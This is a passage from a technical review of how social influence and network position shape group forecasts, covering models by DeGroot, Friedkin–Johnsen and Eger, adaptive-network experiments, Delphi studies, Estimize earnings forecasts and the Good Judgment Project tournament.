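The game also has worse equilibria. Suppose two people are equally accurate, nobody else is more accurate, and both refuse to move. Everyone else settles on some mixture of their two forecasts. Neither has a reason to give way, because whoever did would only adopt the other's forecast, which is no better. A large panel could then be no more accurate than a panel of two. This cannot happen if no two people are equally accurate. Como and colleagues prove that if people reconsider one at a time in random order and choose at random among equally good options, the group approaches the good equilibria with probability one, wherever it starts.

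To work out their best choice, members need to know everyone else's accuracy, centrality and current self-confidence, which is a lot to ask of a panel. The rule also assumes unbiased errors, so it would give a large share to a forecaster who is always a point too high but whose errors have a low variance.

### Learning from past accuracy

People might learn who is accurate by tracking past accuracy. In Eger's model, a group discusses a series of topics. On each one, members keep averaging their views until the views settle, and then they learn the true answer. Each member then adds a fixed amount to the weight they give everyone whose forecast fell within a set distance of the truth, and rescales their weights to sum to one.

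Because everybody sees the same results and makes the same additions, their weights become more alike over time. Each member's influence share then approaches the weight that everyone gives them, and the group's initial weights matter less. A central member with an ordinary record would lose the pull that came from their position. But the rule requires people to be able to hear anyone who has done well. The outer members of a star network see only the central member's forecast, so they could not apply the rule without new links.

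Eger derives the weights that a rational person would choose if they thought everyone's first forecasts were unbiased and independent. These weights are again proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$. Weighting people by how often they come close to the truth only approximates them. In Eger's example, 60 of 100 people have an error variance of 1 and the other 40 have a variance of 2. The ideal weights give the better 60 people 75% of the influence, while weighting by how often people are close gives them between 60% and 68%, depending on how strictly "close" is defined.

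If only very close forecasts count, a person's chance of scoring is proportional to one divided by their typical error, not by its square, so the rule gives the best forecasters too little weight. Counting distant forecasts as well lets nearly everyone score, so the scores don't separate good forecasters from poor ones. At its best, the rule still achieves nearly 80% of the reduction in variance that the ideal weights would bring over a plain mean.

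The effect of adaptive weights depends heavily on whether people score the first forecasts or the final ones. After a discussion that ends in agreement, members are all right or all wrong, so everyone's weight rises by the same amount. Eger shows that the weights then drift toward equality and the group ends up using its plain mean. This removes the central forecasters' pull but gives accurate members no extra weight. Only the first forecasts show who knew something before the others spoke.

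Eger doubts that first forecasts are usually unbiased. In Eger's online survey of more than 100 people, the median answer was within 10% of the truth on only eight of 16 general-knowledge questions, and the mean on only six. The scoring rule can do little to correct bias, because it records how far a forecast was from the truth but not in which direction. Suppose 20 members of a group are unbiased, 80 are one point too high on average, and everyone's random error is typically one point. If only very close forecasts count, each biased member still scores about 60% as often as an unbiased one. Together, the biased members end up with 71% of the influence, and the group's bias falls only from 0.80 to 0.71 points.

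Luck can also give biased members lasting influence. In one of Eger's examples, the true answer is always 0, one person always knows it, and 49 others guess at random between 0 and 1. People score the final forecasts, count anything below 0.2 as correct, and stop adjusting their weights once everyone is right. If only the expert is right on the first topic, the whole group follows the expert from then on. If one guesser is also right, the two share the influence equally and the group's later forecasts average 0.25. The group cannot correct this, because everyone reaches the same final forecast on every topic.

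With 49 guessers, each with a 20% chance of being right, the expert is the only one right on the first topic about once in 56,000 cases. On average, the expert ends up with a tenth of the influence. Eger proves that scoring first forecasts can solve the problem if the reward for being right is large enough, because a topic will eventually come up on which only the experts are right. In this group, that would take about 56,000 topics.

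### Holding on to the first forecast

The Friedkin–Johnsen model extends the DeGroot model to people who never quite give up their first view. Each person has a susceptibility $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and revises by the rule

$$x_i(t+1) = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-a_i)\,x_i(0)$$

Susceptibility ranges from 0, for a person who never changes their forecast, to 1, for a person who follows the DeGroot rule. Members with values in between keep giving some weight to their first forecast, so the group usually settles without agreeing. Influence shares here refer to the mean of the final forecasts.

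When forecasters stay partly attached to their first forecasts, the central member pulls the group less, even if nobody intends this. If all five economists have a susceptibility of one half and otherwise use equal-neighbour averaging, the central member's share falls from 38% to 30% and the group forecast falls from 2.77% to 2.61%.

An organiser can do much more by setting each person's susceptibility separately. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* proves that this can produce any desired set of influence shares if the network is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of listening runs from every member to every other. In other networks, some sets of shares are impossible.

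To see why, imagine that each member starts with an equal portion of the group forecast, which is one fifth for each of the economists. Members pass on a fraction equal to their susceptibility, divided among the people they listen to in proportion to the weights, and keep the rest. They split whatever they receive in the same way, and the total a member has kept when the process ends is that member's influence share. In a strongly connected network, portions can travel from any member to any other, so the organiser only has to make members who would collect too much pass on more of it.

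In the star, the central member hears from all four outer members. If the outer members have a susceptibility of one half, giving the central member a susceptibility of 5/7 leaves each of the five with exactly one fifth of the influence on the group's mean forecast. The central member loses its extra influence because it is more open to the others than they are to it. It ends up forecasting 2.86% and the others 2.29%, so the mean is 2.40%, the same as before they talked.

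Many combinations of susceptibility produce the same shares. If the organiser raises everyone's susceptibility in the right proportions, the extra portions circulate back to where they started, so the shares don't change. Even a group whose members are all very open to persuasion can therefore have the ideal shares, though it takes longer to settle.

The paper uses this freedom to remove bias. Suppose one forecaster is on average 2 points too high and another 1 point too low. Their plain mean is half a point too high. Weighting the first by 1/3 and the second by 2/3 cancels the bias, because 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. In a larger group, the organiser can pair each member who is too high with one who is too low, weight each pair so that its biases cancel, and combine the pairs in any proportions. The least biased member doesn't have to get the most weight, and everyone can keep some influence.

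If all the biases have the same sign, positive weights cannot cancel them, and the group does best by putting all the weight on its least biased member. With biases of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, the group forecast is then half a point too high. The organiser achieves this by making everyone else fully susceptible, so that only the least biased member still gives weight to their own first forecast. To identify that member, the organiser needs to know only that everyone errs upward, because the least biased member's forecasts are then the lowest on average.

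When some forecasters are biased upward and others downward, the organiser must know the relative sizes of their biases to cancel them. The organiser can estimate these from past questions if everyone's bias grows or shrinks by the same factor from one question to the next, because the same weights will still cancel the biases. If the biases change in other ways, the weights can introduce an error. Suppose the forecaster who used to be 2 points too high is now 1 point too high, while the other is still 1 point too low. Their plain mean is now unbiased, but the weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make the forecast a third of a point too low.

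Removing bias can also increase random error, because unequal weights reduce the effective number of forecasters. For the pair with biases of +2 and −1, the unequal weights give a lower expected squared error than the plain mean only if each person's random error is typically below about 2.1 points. The same method can minimise total squared error instead, but the organiser must also know everyone's random error. Setting susceptibilities is much easier in software, such as a network of sensors or AI agents, than in people.

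### Forecasting something that keeps changing

In all the models so far, each question has a fixed answer. Growth, inflation and demand keep changing, so a neighbour's estimate may be well informed but out of date. Dasaratha and colleagues model a quantity that in each period equals all or a fixed fraction of its previous value, plus a random change. Each person receives a new private signal about it and sees their neighbours' estimates from the previous period.

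People combine this information using the best possible weights, which depend on how large their neighbours' errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. The errors depend on the weights the neighbours use, so Dasaratha and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which everyone's weights are the best response to everyone else's. At equilibrium the weights stay the same from period to period, so people behave much as in the DeGroot model, but with weights that reflect reliability.

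Influence here means the total weight that everyone's later estimates give to one person's signal from one period. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, where the quantity being estimated is fixed, influence is proportional to a person's precision and to their number of neighbours. Precision matters much more when the quantity changes. Dasaratha and colleagues simulated networks of 40 people with five neighbours each, half of them with better signals. When the error variances were 1 and 2, the better-informed people had about 6.3 times the influence of the others, though their signals were only twice as precise.

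When all signals were equally good, influence remained roughly proportional to the number of neighbours. Someone with ten neighbours had about nine times the influence of someone with one. The best weights reward accuracy more strongly, but they do not reduce the influence that comes from position alone.

New information is worth more when the quantity being forecast keeps changing. Neighbours have two reasons to listen to people with better signals. These people make better estimates, and they put more weight on their own signal, which is recent and independent of what everyone else already knows. People with more neighbours also make better estimates, but they rely more on what those neighbours said, which is older and overlaps with what others have heard.

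How well the group does depends on whether its members have different kinds of signal. Suppose growth was 2% two quarters ago and 3% last quarter, and a reader follows many newsletters. Each newsletter knows the 2% figure and has its own noisy signal about last quarter's growth. If they all put 60% of their weight on the new signal, their estimates average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6%. The random errors cancel, but every estimate includes the old figure, so following more newsletters does not bring the average up to 3%.

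Now suppose half the newsletters have better signals and put 80% weight on them, while the rest put only 40% on theirs. The two groups average 2.8% and 2.4%. A reader who knows the weights can recover the recent figure of exactly 3% by taking 1.5 times the first average minus half the second. The less informed newsletters get a negative weight because their estimates show how much old news is in the others' estimates.

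Dasaratha and colleagues prove that this works in large random networks if everyone has many neighbours of at least two kinds, and the error in what people learn from others then shrinks toward zero as the network grows. If everyone's signals are equally good and everyone hears everyone, the error never disappears, however large the group. Adding noise to one person's signal can make everyone better off, because it gives the others something to subtract. People who use only positive weights, including those who treat their neighbours' estimates as independent, cannot get rid of the old information. If everyone's best weights happen to be positive, the whole group would gain if each person put slightly more weight on their own signal than is best for them individually.

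The two kinds of signal have to be quite different. If the newsletters put 60% and 50% on their new signals, the reader would need weights of 5 and −4, which would magnify any leftover error in the averages. Dasaratha and colleagues also found that small differences in signal quality hardly helped when they ran the model on networks of real relationships in Indian villages. But raising the error variance of half the signals by 50%, and lowering it for the rest to keep the total information the same, achieved about half of the possible gain. That improvement was much larger than the advantage of the best village network over a typical one.

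### Following popular people

Adaptive weights can also track popularity instead of accuracy, because panel members can often see how many colleagues follow someone more easily than they can judge how accurate that person is. Suppose each member weights everyone in their neighbourhood (the people they hear, themselves included) in proportion to the size of that person's own neighbourhood. When links are mutual, a member's share of influence is then proportional to the size of their neighbourhood times the sum of the neighbourhood sizes of everyone in it. Popular members gain influence both because more people listen to them and because each listener gives them more weight.

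The five economists would settle at 3.07% under this rule, compared with 2.77% under equal-neighbour averaging. The table compares this rule with its opposite, which weights each neighbour in inverse proportion to the size of that neighbour's neighbourhood. The disagreement columns show how much of the slowest-fading disagreement remains after each round.

| Weighting rule | Central share, star of 5 | Disagreement left per round, star of 5 | Central share, star of 100 | Disagreement left per round, star of 100 |
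|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount popular neighbours | 24% | 71% | 1.9% | 98% |
| Equal-neighbour averaging | 38% | 50% | 34% | 50% |
| Favour popular neighbours | 54% | 33% | 60% | 64% |

Following popular people speeds up agreement in the star of five but makes the forecast less accurate, and in the star of 100 it makes agreement slower as well as the forecast less accurate. The outer members adopt nearly all of the central member's forecast while the central member moves most of the way toward theirs, so the two sides keep overshooting each other. After one round, the central member's first forecast makes up 97% of the group forecast. Once the group settles, its forecast is less accurate than the average of three independent forecasts.

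Discounting popular neighbours gives the same group of 100 people an effective size of about 99. Members converge very slowly, with the outer members taking about 35 rounds to halve their differences. This hardly affects the group forecast, because the central member's weight has already fallen to 1.9% after one round.

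## Can people learn whom to trust?

Following popular people makes sense only if they became popular by being right. That could happen if group members can see how accurate everyone has been and change whom they listen to. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 1,421 people (*Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, 2020).

### Choosing whom to follow

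Participants worked in groups of 12 for 20 rounds. Each round they looked at a scatter plot and estimated its correlation, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some people got clear plots and others got poor ones, with few points, outliers or a curved pattern. Each person's plots stayed at the same quality for ten rounds, and then the experimenters reshuffled the qualities for the last ten. Nobody knew how good their own or anyone else's plots were.

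Everyone began each round with a private estimate. People in a network then saw the estimates of up to three others, updated live, and could revise their own before submitting it. In the first experiment, some groups had a fixed network, with three neighbours per person. In others, members saw everyone's results after each round and chose up to three people to follow in the next one. The remaining participants worked alone.

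When group members could choose whom to follow, the error of the group's mean estimate was 18% lower than in fixed networks. It was 40% lower in rounds 6–10 and 16–20, after members had had five rounds to see who was doing well. These reductions are about 0.03 and 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1.

In the second experiment every network group could choose whom to follow, and the groups differed in which scores their members saw.

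| Comparison | Group error, all 20 rounds | Group error, once the network had adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to follow, against fixed neighbours | 18% lower | 40% lower |
| Seeing one's own score, against seeing no scores | 11% lower (P = 0.10) | 29% lower |
| Seeing everyone's scores, against seeing only one's own | 16% lower | 29% lower |

The quality of the scores matters as well as their number. Almaatouq and colleagues simulated groups whose members average their views as in the DeGroot model and then change whom they follow. Members are most likely to drop someone when both have recently made large errors, and they tend to replace that person with someone accurate (*The Wisdom of the Network*, Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues, 2018, an earlier version of the paper). With more noise in the scores, the adaptive groups' advantage shrank until they did no better than the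 plain mean of independent estimates.

The simulations also showed that groups that switched quickly did better when the quality of members' information changed often. When it seldom changed, slower switching let groups learn for longer and end up more accurate.

### Following accurate people and holding firm

Almaatouq and colleagues attribute the results to two mechanisms that can work together. One is that people follow those who have been accurate. The networks started out even and became centralized, averaging 0.58 on Freeman's centralization index before the reshuffle. The index fell by about 0.05 just afterwards, as people looked for new sources. The correlation between a person's accuracy and their number of followers was 0.62 when members saw everyone's scores and 0.3 when they saw only their own.

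In the star experiment, chance had chosen the central member. Here past results did, and influence moved toward people with clear plots.

The correlation was still 0.2 when members saw no scores. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that people who feel sure of an answer conclude that a neighbour who disagrees is probably wrong, and trust that neighbour less in later rounds. If people are surer when they are right, they can learn something about their neighbours without seeing the correct answer.

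Once the networks had adapted, the mean estimate of all 12 members in the groups that chose whom to follow had an error 16% lower than that of the best person in a group working alone. Copying the best member cannot fully explain this, because a group that only copied could do no better than that member. Even the members with the best private estimates gained a little, cutting their error by about 7% in the first experiment. The best performer overall is rarely the best in every round, and can gain from listening when someone else has a better estimate.

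The other mechanism is that accurate people revise their estimates less. Suppose the truth is 100, Ann says 110 and Bob says 150. If each moves halfway to the other, their mean stays at 130. If Bob moves halfway but Ann moves only a tenth of the way, he ends at 130 and she ends at 114, so the mean falls to 122. The group gets closer to the truth because Ann moved less, although neither of them knew who was right.

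The fixed networks give some evidence of this, as the four-link networks did in the star experiment. Everyone in the fixed networks had three neighbours, yet in the earlier version's figures the error of their mean estimate was 0.047 lower than for people working alone. Letting people choose whom to follow lowered the error by a further 0.031, so about three fifths of the total gain came without that choice. Private estimates were equally good in all conditions, so this gain came from the exchange and not from better reading of the plots.

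### Do accurate people hold firm?

Evidence that people do learn whom to trust goes back to early laboratory tests of the Delphi method, a procedure for collecting expert opinion. Panel members answer anonymously, receive a summary of everyone's answers from a facilitator, and then answer again. In the tests, people answered general-knowledge questions and saw the group's median before their second attempt. The median changed on 140 questions and became more accurate on 89 of them (64%).

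The researchers divided participants into holdouts, who kept their first answers, and swingers, who changed them. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate. When the swingers moved toward the group's average, the average shifted toward the holdouts' answers.

But holdouts also tended to start near the median, which gave them less reason to move. The distance of people's answers from the median predicted their revisions much better than the distance from the truth did. Some of the holdouts' firmness therefore came from starting near the median rather than from knowledge.

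*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, the 2017 star-network study, compares people whose first answers were equally far from their neighbours' average. More accurate people revised less, but the correlation between a person's error and the size of their revision was 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how much people moved. The correlation was 0.13 in the first revision and 0.37 in the second, so a panel that revises only once would benefit less from this tendency.

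### Using resistance to find the informed

If resisting influence is a sign of knowledge, an organiser could use it to pick out the people worth listening to. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, tried this on the answers from the Zurich experiment. They measured how far each person moved toward the group on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that people misjudge by large factors. If a person first says $x_1$, sees a group whose geometric mean is $x_s$, and then says $x_2$, the weight they gave to the group is

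$$w = \frac{\log x_2 - \log x_1}{\log x_s - \log x_1}$$

Someone who moves from 400 to 283 after seeing a group at 200 has a weight of one half. The average weight was 0.53, but many people were close to 0 and did not move, and many others were close to 1 and adopted the group's figure.

Madirolas and de Polavieja then removed people one by one, starting with those who had changed their answers most, and took the geometric mean of the remaining people's first answers. They looked for the point at which this mean began to differ significantly from the whole group's. The method uses neither the correct answer nor any record of past accuracy.

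| Question | Correct answer | Whole group | People who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 302 | 714 |
| Rapes registered in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 257 | 624 |
| Assaults registered in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 | 6,170 |
| Swiss population density (people per km²) | 184 | 115 | 171–177 |

For population density, the main method found no distinct group of resisters, and the figures come from a second method that looks for clusters of similar answers. Neither method found a useful group for the other two questions, on murders and Zurich's population growth.

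The border question suggests why people who resist changing their answers might know more. The ends of the border are 288 km apart in a straight line, and the people who changed their answers most had started with low answers close to that distance. Someone who had pictured the winding border would have had a reason to reject such figures. Madirolas and de Polavieja offer this as a possible explanation, since nobody asked participants how they had reached their answers.

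The improvements are large, but they come from one data set and from several variants of the method. In all four successful cases, the group's answer was far too low and the resisters' answers were higher, so the method still needs testing on groups that guess too high. It might also stop working if forecasters knew about it, because anyone who wanted more influence could refuse to change their answer.

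Stated confidence could not replace resistance as a way to select people. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and selecting the most confident did not improve any of the six answers. The ratings accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much people changed their answers. This is another reason to doubt that a panel can weight its members by how certain they say they are.

The resisters were also mostly different people on different questions. Only one pair of questions, on the border and on rapes, shared significantly more resisters than expected by chance. An organiser could therefore use resistance to decide whose answer to trust on one question, but not to choose a permanent set of reliable members.

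### When firmness does not follow accuracy

In the later experiment comparing chat with exchanging numbers, Becker and colleagues found that groups that exchanged numbers improved in 45% of the new trials, compared with 61% in the earlier data. Groups improved when their less accurate members revised more than their accurate ones, and got worse when the accurate members revised more.

The example of Ann and Bob shows that this pattern follows almost from arithmetic alone. The experiment casts doubt on whether accurate people reliably move less. Becker and colleagues say that chance might explain the disappointing result. They also suggest that features of their questions may have weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. People may have a sense of how well they counted from a photograph, but few know how good their guess at the price of a Van Gogh drawing is. Participants also answered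 only one question each, so they had no chance to find out how good they were.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, ran a test closer to real forecasting. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each person then read 6 to 18 earlier answers from other people, with reasons. Two thirds of these answers always disagreed with the person's own.

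Even so, participants changed at most about one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse were about equally common, so the exchange did not clearly improve accuracy. People who started out less confident were no more likely to change their minds.

On eight of the ten questions, most participants had started out right, so equal numbers of changes in each direction imply that people who were wrong were somewhat more likely to change. If 65 of 100 forecasters start out right and five switch each way, 8% of those who were right and 14% of those who were wrong have changed, but 65 are still right. Accurate people can therefore be less likely to change their answers than inaccurate ones without the group improving. The test was hard, however, because the experimenters chose the mix of answers that people saw, so the majority's view carried no information about the truth.

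### Would humbler forecasters do better?

Perhaps people could learn when to keep their estimates and when to revise them. Psychologists define intellectual humility as knowing that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them when the evidence is good. Mahjabin and Baten (2025), in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, simulated its effect using estimates from 1,837 people in four earlier experiments.

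The simulated members revise twice, as in the DeGroot model, but the weight they give their own estimate varies. They give it more weight when their evidence is better than their neighbours' and less when it is worse. They also give more weight to neighbours from their own political party. Humble members respond more to the quality of the evidence and less to party.

In Mahjabin and Baten's simulations, which were based on political questions, the squared error of the group's mean was 12.6% lower with humble members. Members' own squared errors fell by 19.5%, but their estimates also became less diverse, which offset 6.9 points of that gain, as the diversity prediction theorem implies. Humility also brought the estimates of Democrats and Republicans closer together. Estimates were more accurate with humble members in every network tested, including the star.

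Most of this follows from the assumptions. The original participants gave no evidence for their estimates, so Mahjabin and Baten gave each simulated member an evidence-quality score that was higher for people with more accurate estimates. They also made humble members better at reading this signal of who was right. The underlying data contain only a weak signal of that kind. On the four political questions, people with larger errors tended to keep slightly less weight on their own estimates (correlations between −0.12 and −0.19).

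Bolger and colleagues offer a rough comparison with real people. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their forecasts more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more than other participants'. Being willing to change a forecast helps only if people can also tell which arguments are right.

### What learning requires

The scatter-plot groups worked under conditions that made learning easy. They did the same task 20 times and found out the correct answer within minutes, and the quality of each member's information stayed the same for ten rounds at a time.

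Many forecasting questions do not repeat in this way. Bolger and colleagues point out that some of the signs forecasters rely on, such as a leader's character and past conduct, are rare or unique. People cannot learn from repeated outcomes how reliable such signs are.

Scores also arrive slowly. The scatter-plot groups needed about five rounds to adapt, which would take more than a year for a panel that forecasts quarterly and five years for one that forecasts annually. Luck can hide a difference in skill over so few results. Suppose one forecaster has a typical error of 1 point and another 1.2 points, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. After five questions, the better forecaster has the better record (the lower total squared error) only about 65% of the time. After 20 questions, or five years of quarterly forecasts, this rises to about 79%.

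A track record is useful only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. In the star-network study, accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another. People would have had to answer 23 quantity questions, or 34 percentage questions, for their scores to have a correlation of 0.5 with their scores on the same number of new questions. Skill was more consistent in the early Delphi tests, where accuracy on half of a set of 20 general-knowledge questions had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 with accuracy on the other half.

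Economic forecasters may have steadier skills than people guessing the calories in a meal, but the economy can also change in ways that favour different forecasters, much as the experimenters reshuffled the plots. Bolger and colleagues note that organisers usually call in expert panels when there are too few data for statistical methods. This shortage also leaves panel members with little evidence about which colleagues to follow.

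## Do influential forecasters pull the consensus in real forecasting?

Earnings forecasters build a track record faster than most expert panels because listed companies report earnings every quarter. On Estimize, an open website founded in 2011, professional analysts, students and other volunteers forecast the earnings per share that companies are about to announce. The site publishes the average of their forecasts as its consensus. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) used the site's records and an experiment on its users to test whether seeing other people's forecasts makes the consensus more accurate.

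### Looking before forecasting

Estimize users made their forecasts one after another. Each company's page showed the current consensus, every individual forecast and the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. The site also logged page views, so Da and Huang could tell who had kept the page open for more than five seconds before forecasting. Their main sample has 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. For a typical announcement, users had looked at the page before making about 36% of the forecasts.

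Da and Huang first measured how much weight people gave to their own information. Suppose the best weight for someone is *h* and they use *k*. If *k* is too large, their forecasts usually turn out too high when they are above the consensus and too low when they are below it. The slope of forecast error against distance from the consensus approaches 1 − *h*/*k*. This slope was 0.42 for users who had not looked at the page and 0.15 for those who had, so they gave their own information about 1.7 and 1.2 times the best weight, respectively. Looking at the page therefore brought people closer to the weights that were best for their own forecasts.

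However, people who look at the consensus may differ from people who don't, since someone with little information of their own has more reason to check it. To remove this difference, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the Estimize forecasts from randomly chosen users but still showed them the Wall Street average. Da and Huang matched each of these blind forecasts with one made at about the same time by another user who could see the full page. The two sets of forecasters had similar experience and past accuracy. After a blind user made a forecast, the site restored the full page and the user could revise.

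| Comparison | Individual forecasts | Average of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Site records: users who looked, against users who did not | Looking cut the error by 0.3 to 0.7 cents | Users who had not looked did better in 59% of 2,127 announcements |
| Experiment: full page, against hidden forecasts | Full page cut the error by 0.2 cents | Hidden forecasts did better in 62 of 103 announcements |
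| Pilot: the same users, before and after the site restored the page | More accurate after in 10 of 13 announcements | More accurate before in 10 of 13, with one tie |

In all three comparisons, seeing the page made individuals more accurate but usually made their average forecast less accurate. The forecasts also became more alike, as the diversity prediction theorem implies.

The site records probably exaggerate the damage. Most forecasts came from users who had not looked at other users' forecasts, so the average of those forecasts usually had more members, and that alone would make it more accurate. Da and Huang also estimate that the consensus error is 3.8 cents larger when everyone has looked than when nobody has, which is more than the median error of three cents. The difference falls to about 0.8 cents when they measure each consensus against the Wall Street average for the same announcement.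 One possible reason is that users look more often when a company is hard to forecast.

The experiment avoids both problems, but its result is less certain than the paper implies. Da and Huang give a p-value below 0.0001 for 62 wins in 103, whereas a plain sign test gives about 0.02. In the pilot, most of the ten wins were by less than half a cent, while one loss, on the drug company Gilead, was by almost three cents and cancelled nearly all the gains. Over the 13 announcements, the total error was the same before and after users saw the page.

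Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from every user in November 2015 until they had made their own. The site's consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time in the year after the change. The gain was largest for announcements with up to ten forecasts, and for those with more than 30 it could have been chance (P = 0.09). Da and Huang had no similar site with visible forecasts for comparison, so other changes over the period may explain part of the rise.

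### The displayed average as a central member

A displayed average has the same position as the central member of a star network because everyone sees it. It only combines members' forecasts, so the value people see depends on who forecast first.

Suppose two equally good analysts make independent errors, typically of one cent. If they forecast separately, their average has a typical error of 0.71 cents. If the second analyst sees the first forecast and sensibly moves halfway to it, the second forecast's typical error falls to 0.71 cents. But the average of the two forecasts now gives the first analyst's information three quarters of the weight, and its typical error rises to 0.79 cents. Moving halfway is best for the second analyst's own forecast but makes the average less accurate, because the average already includes the first forecast.

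The same thing happens on a larger scale when users keep arriving. If each of them moves a fraction *w* of the way from their own view to the average displayed at that moment, the first forecast's influence share after *n* people is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{n} \frac{t-1+w}{t}$$

Da and Huang's regression on 104 pairs of blind and revised forecasts from the pilot implies that users moved about 53% of the way to the displayed consensus, so one half is a realistic value for *w*. With that value and 20 forecasters, the usual number of forecasts for an announcement, the first forecast carries 25% of the weight instead of 5%, and the last carries 2.5%. The 20 forecasts are then equivalent to about ten independent ones. If only a third of the forecasters look at the consensus, the first forecast's share is about 9%.

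Early forecasts on Estimize were also less accurate, missing by about a cent more than those made in the last three days before an announcement. Da and Huang checked whether early errors lasted by comparing the average forecast from before the final five days with the average from those days. The two averages were more likely to miss in the same direction when more of the late forecasters had looked at the page.

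Hiding the average until people have forecast only delays its pull on them. The Estimize consensus uses each person's latest forecast, so the pull returns when people see the average and then revise.

### Do prominent users lead others astray?

To find influential users, Da and Huang counted how often users opened one another's pages and applied Google's PageRank to the counts, which gave more weight to views from influential users. They also ranked users by how many forecasts they had made, how often others had viewed them and how often later forecasts moved toward theirs. They treated users in the top fifth as influential.

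Da and Huang contradict themselves on whether influential users were better forecasters. They report from a regression that a user's average accuracy and bias did not affect PageRank, but later write, without giving figures, that influential users were more accurate on average.

Users who had looked at the page gave less weight to their own information than users who had not, and this gap was larger when many influential users had already forecast. Da and Huang conclude that people follow influential users more, but their coefficients weaken this conclusion. Among users who had looked, the slope that measures excess weight on their own information was only slightly lower when many influential users had forecast (0.25) than when few had (0.29). Most of the widening came from users who had not looked, who gave even more excess weight to their own information when many influential users had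 forecast.

A second test followed the consensus over time. When influential users forecast above the current consensus well before the announcement, the consensus was higher in the last five days before it, and when they forecast below, it was lower. This could happen without influence, because good news would raise everybody's forecasts. Da and Huang therefore checked whether the company's share price had risen or fallen relative to the market on the day of the forecast. An optimistic forecast on a day when the price fell probably did not reflect good news.

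The consensus still moved toward such forecasts, though by less. Going from no optimistic influential forecasts to one was associated with a rise in the consensus of about 0.2 cents if the price had fallen and 0.4 to 0.5 cents if it had risen. Optimistic forecasts made after the price had fallen also made the final consensus slightly less accurate, by up to 0.2 cents. Da and Huang's reasoning predicts the same harm from pessimistic forecasts made after the price had risen, but these moved the consensus without detectably affecting its accuracy. Overall, the results are evidence of a small pull on the consensus.

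Wall Street analysts seem to rely on the consensus about as much as Estimize users do. The slope for all Estimize users together was 0.18, and Da and Huang note that Chen and Jiang had earlier found a similar value for analysts at brokerage firms. Both groups gave their own information about 1.2 times the best weight, so on average they leaned away from the consensus. Some of this leaning may be strategic, because a forecaster who gains more from a bold success than they lose from a bold failure has a reason to exaggerate. The average could still hide a few prominent analysts whom many colleagues follow.

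Surveys of macroeconomic forecasters are harder to use for this purpose. The Philadelphia Fed survey that Siqueira Neto and Fontanari analysed records what each economist forecast, but not whose forecasts they had read.

### Teams in a forecasting tournament

In geopolitical forecasting, sharing seems to have helped. In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments as part of its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes two years of these experiments, covering 199 questions.

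In the first year, they randomly assigned people to forecast alone, alone while seeing the distribution of other people's forecasts, or in online teams of up to 25. Team members could share news, reasons and their own forecasts, but the website did not systematically display everyone's numbers. A fourth group traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens.

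Mellers and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. On their scale, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. The table shows the average scores of people without training in probability, for questions open for at least a month.

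| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Seeing the numbers helped a little, and working in a team helped much more, especially near the end. Teams also forecast somewhat more often, but their advantage remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the number and timing of forecasts.

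These are individual scores, and on Estimize individuals improved while their average got worse. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, compared the combined forecasts from the first year. Teams again did best, and seeing other people's forecasts helped. The size of the advantage depended on the method of combining the forecasts. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, which covers 261 events and more than 2,400 people, the market's price was more accurate than a simple average of survey forecasts. Everyone in a market can see the price, so showing people the crowd's view does not always make its forecast worse. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by moving it, which gives them a reason not to follow it.

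Several differences could explain why sharing helped in the tournament but not on Estimize. Earnings forecasters could already see the Wall Street average, so they had a good starting point even when other users' forecasts were hidden. Political questions often depend on facts that few people know. Ungar and colleagues point out that people who know little tend to answer near 50%, which pulls the group's average toward 50%. A teammate who posts a relevant news article gives them a reason to give a more confident answer. Tournament teams also received extra training in working together and could follow their performance on leaderboards, so Mellers and colleagues' comparison measures the combined effect of these features, not the effect of sharing forecasts alone.

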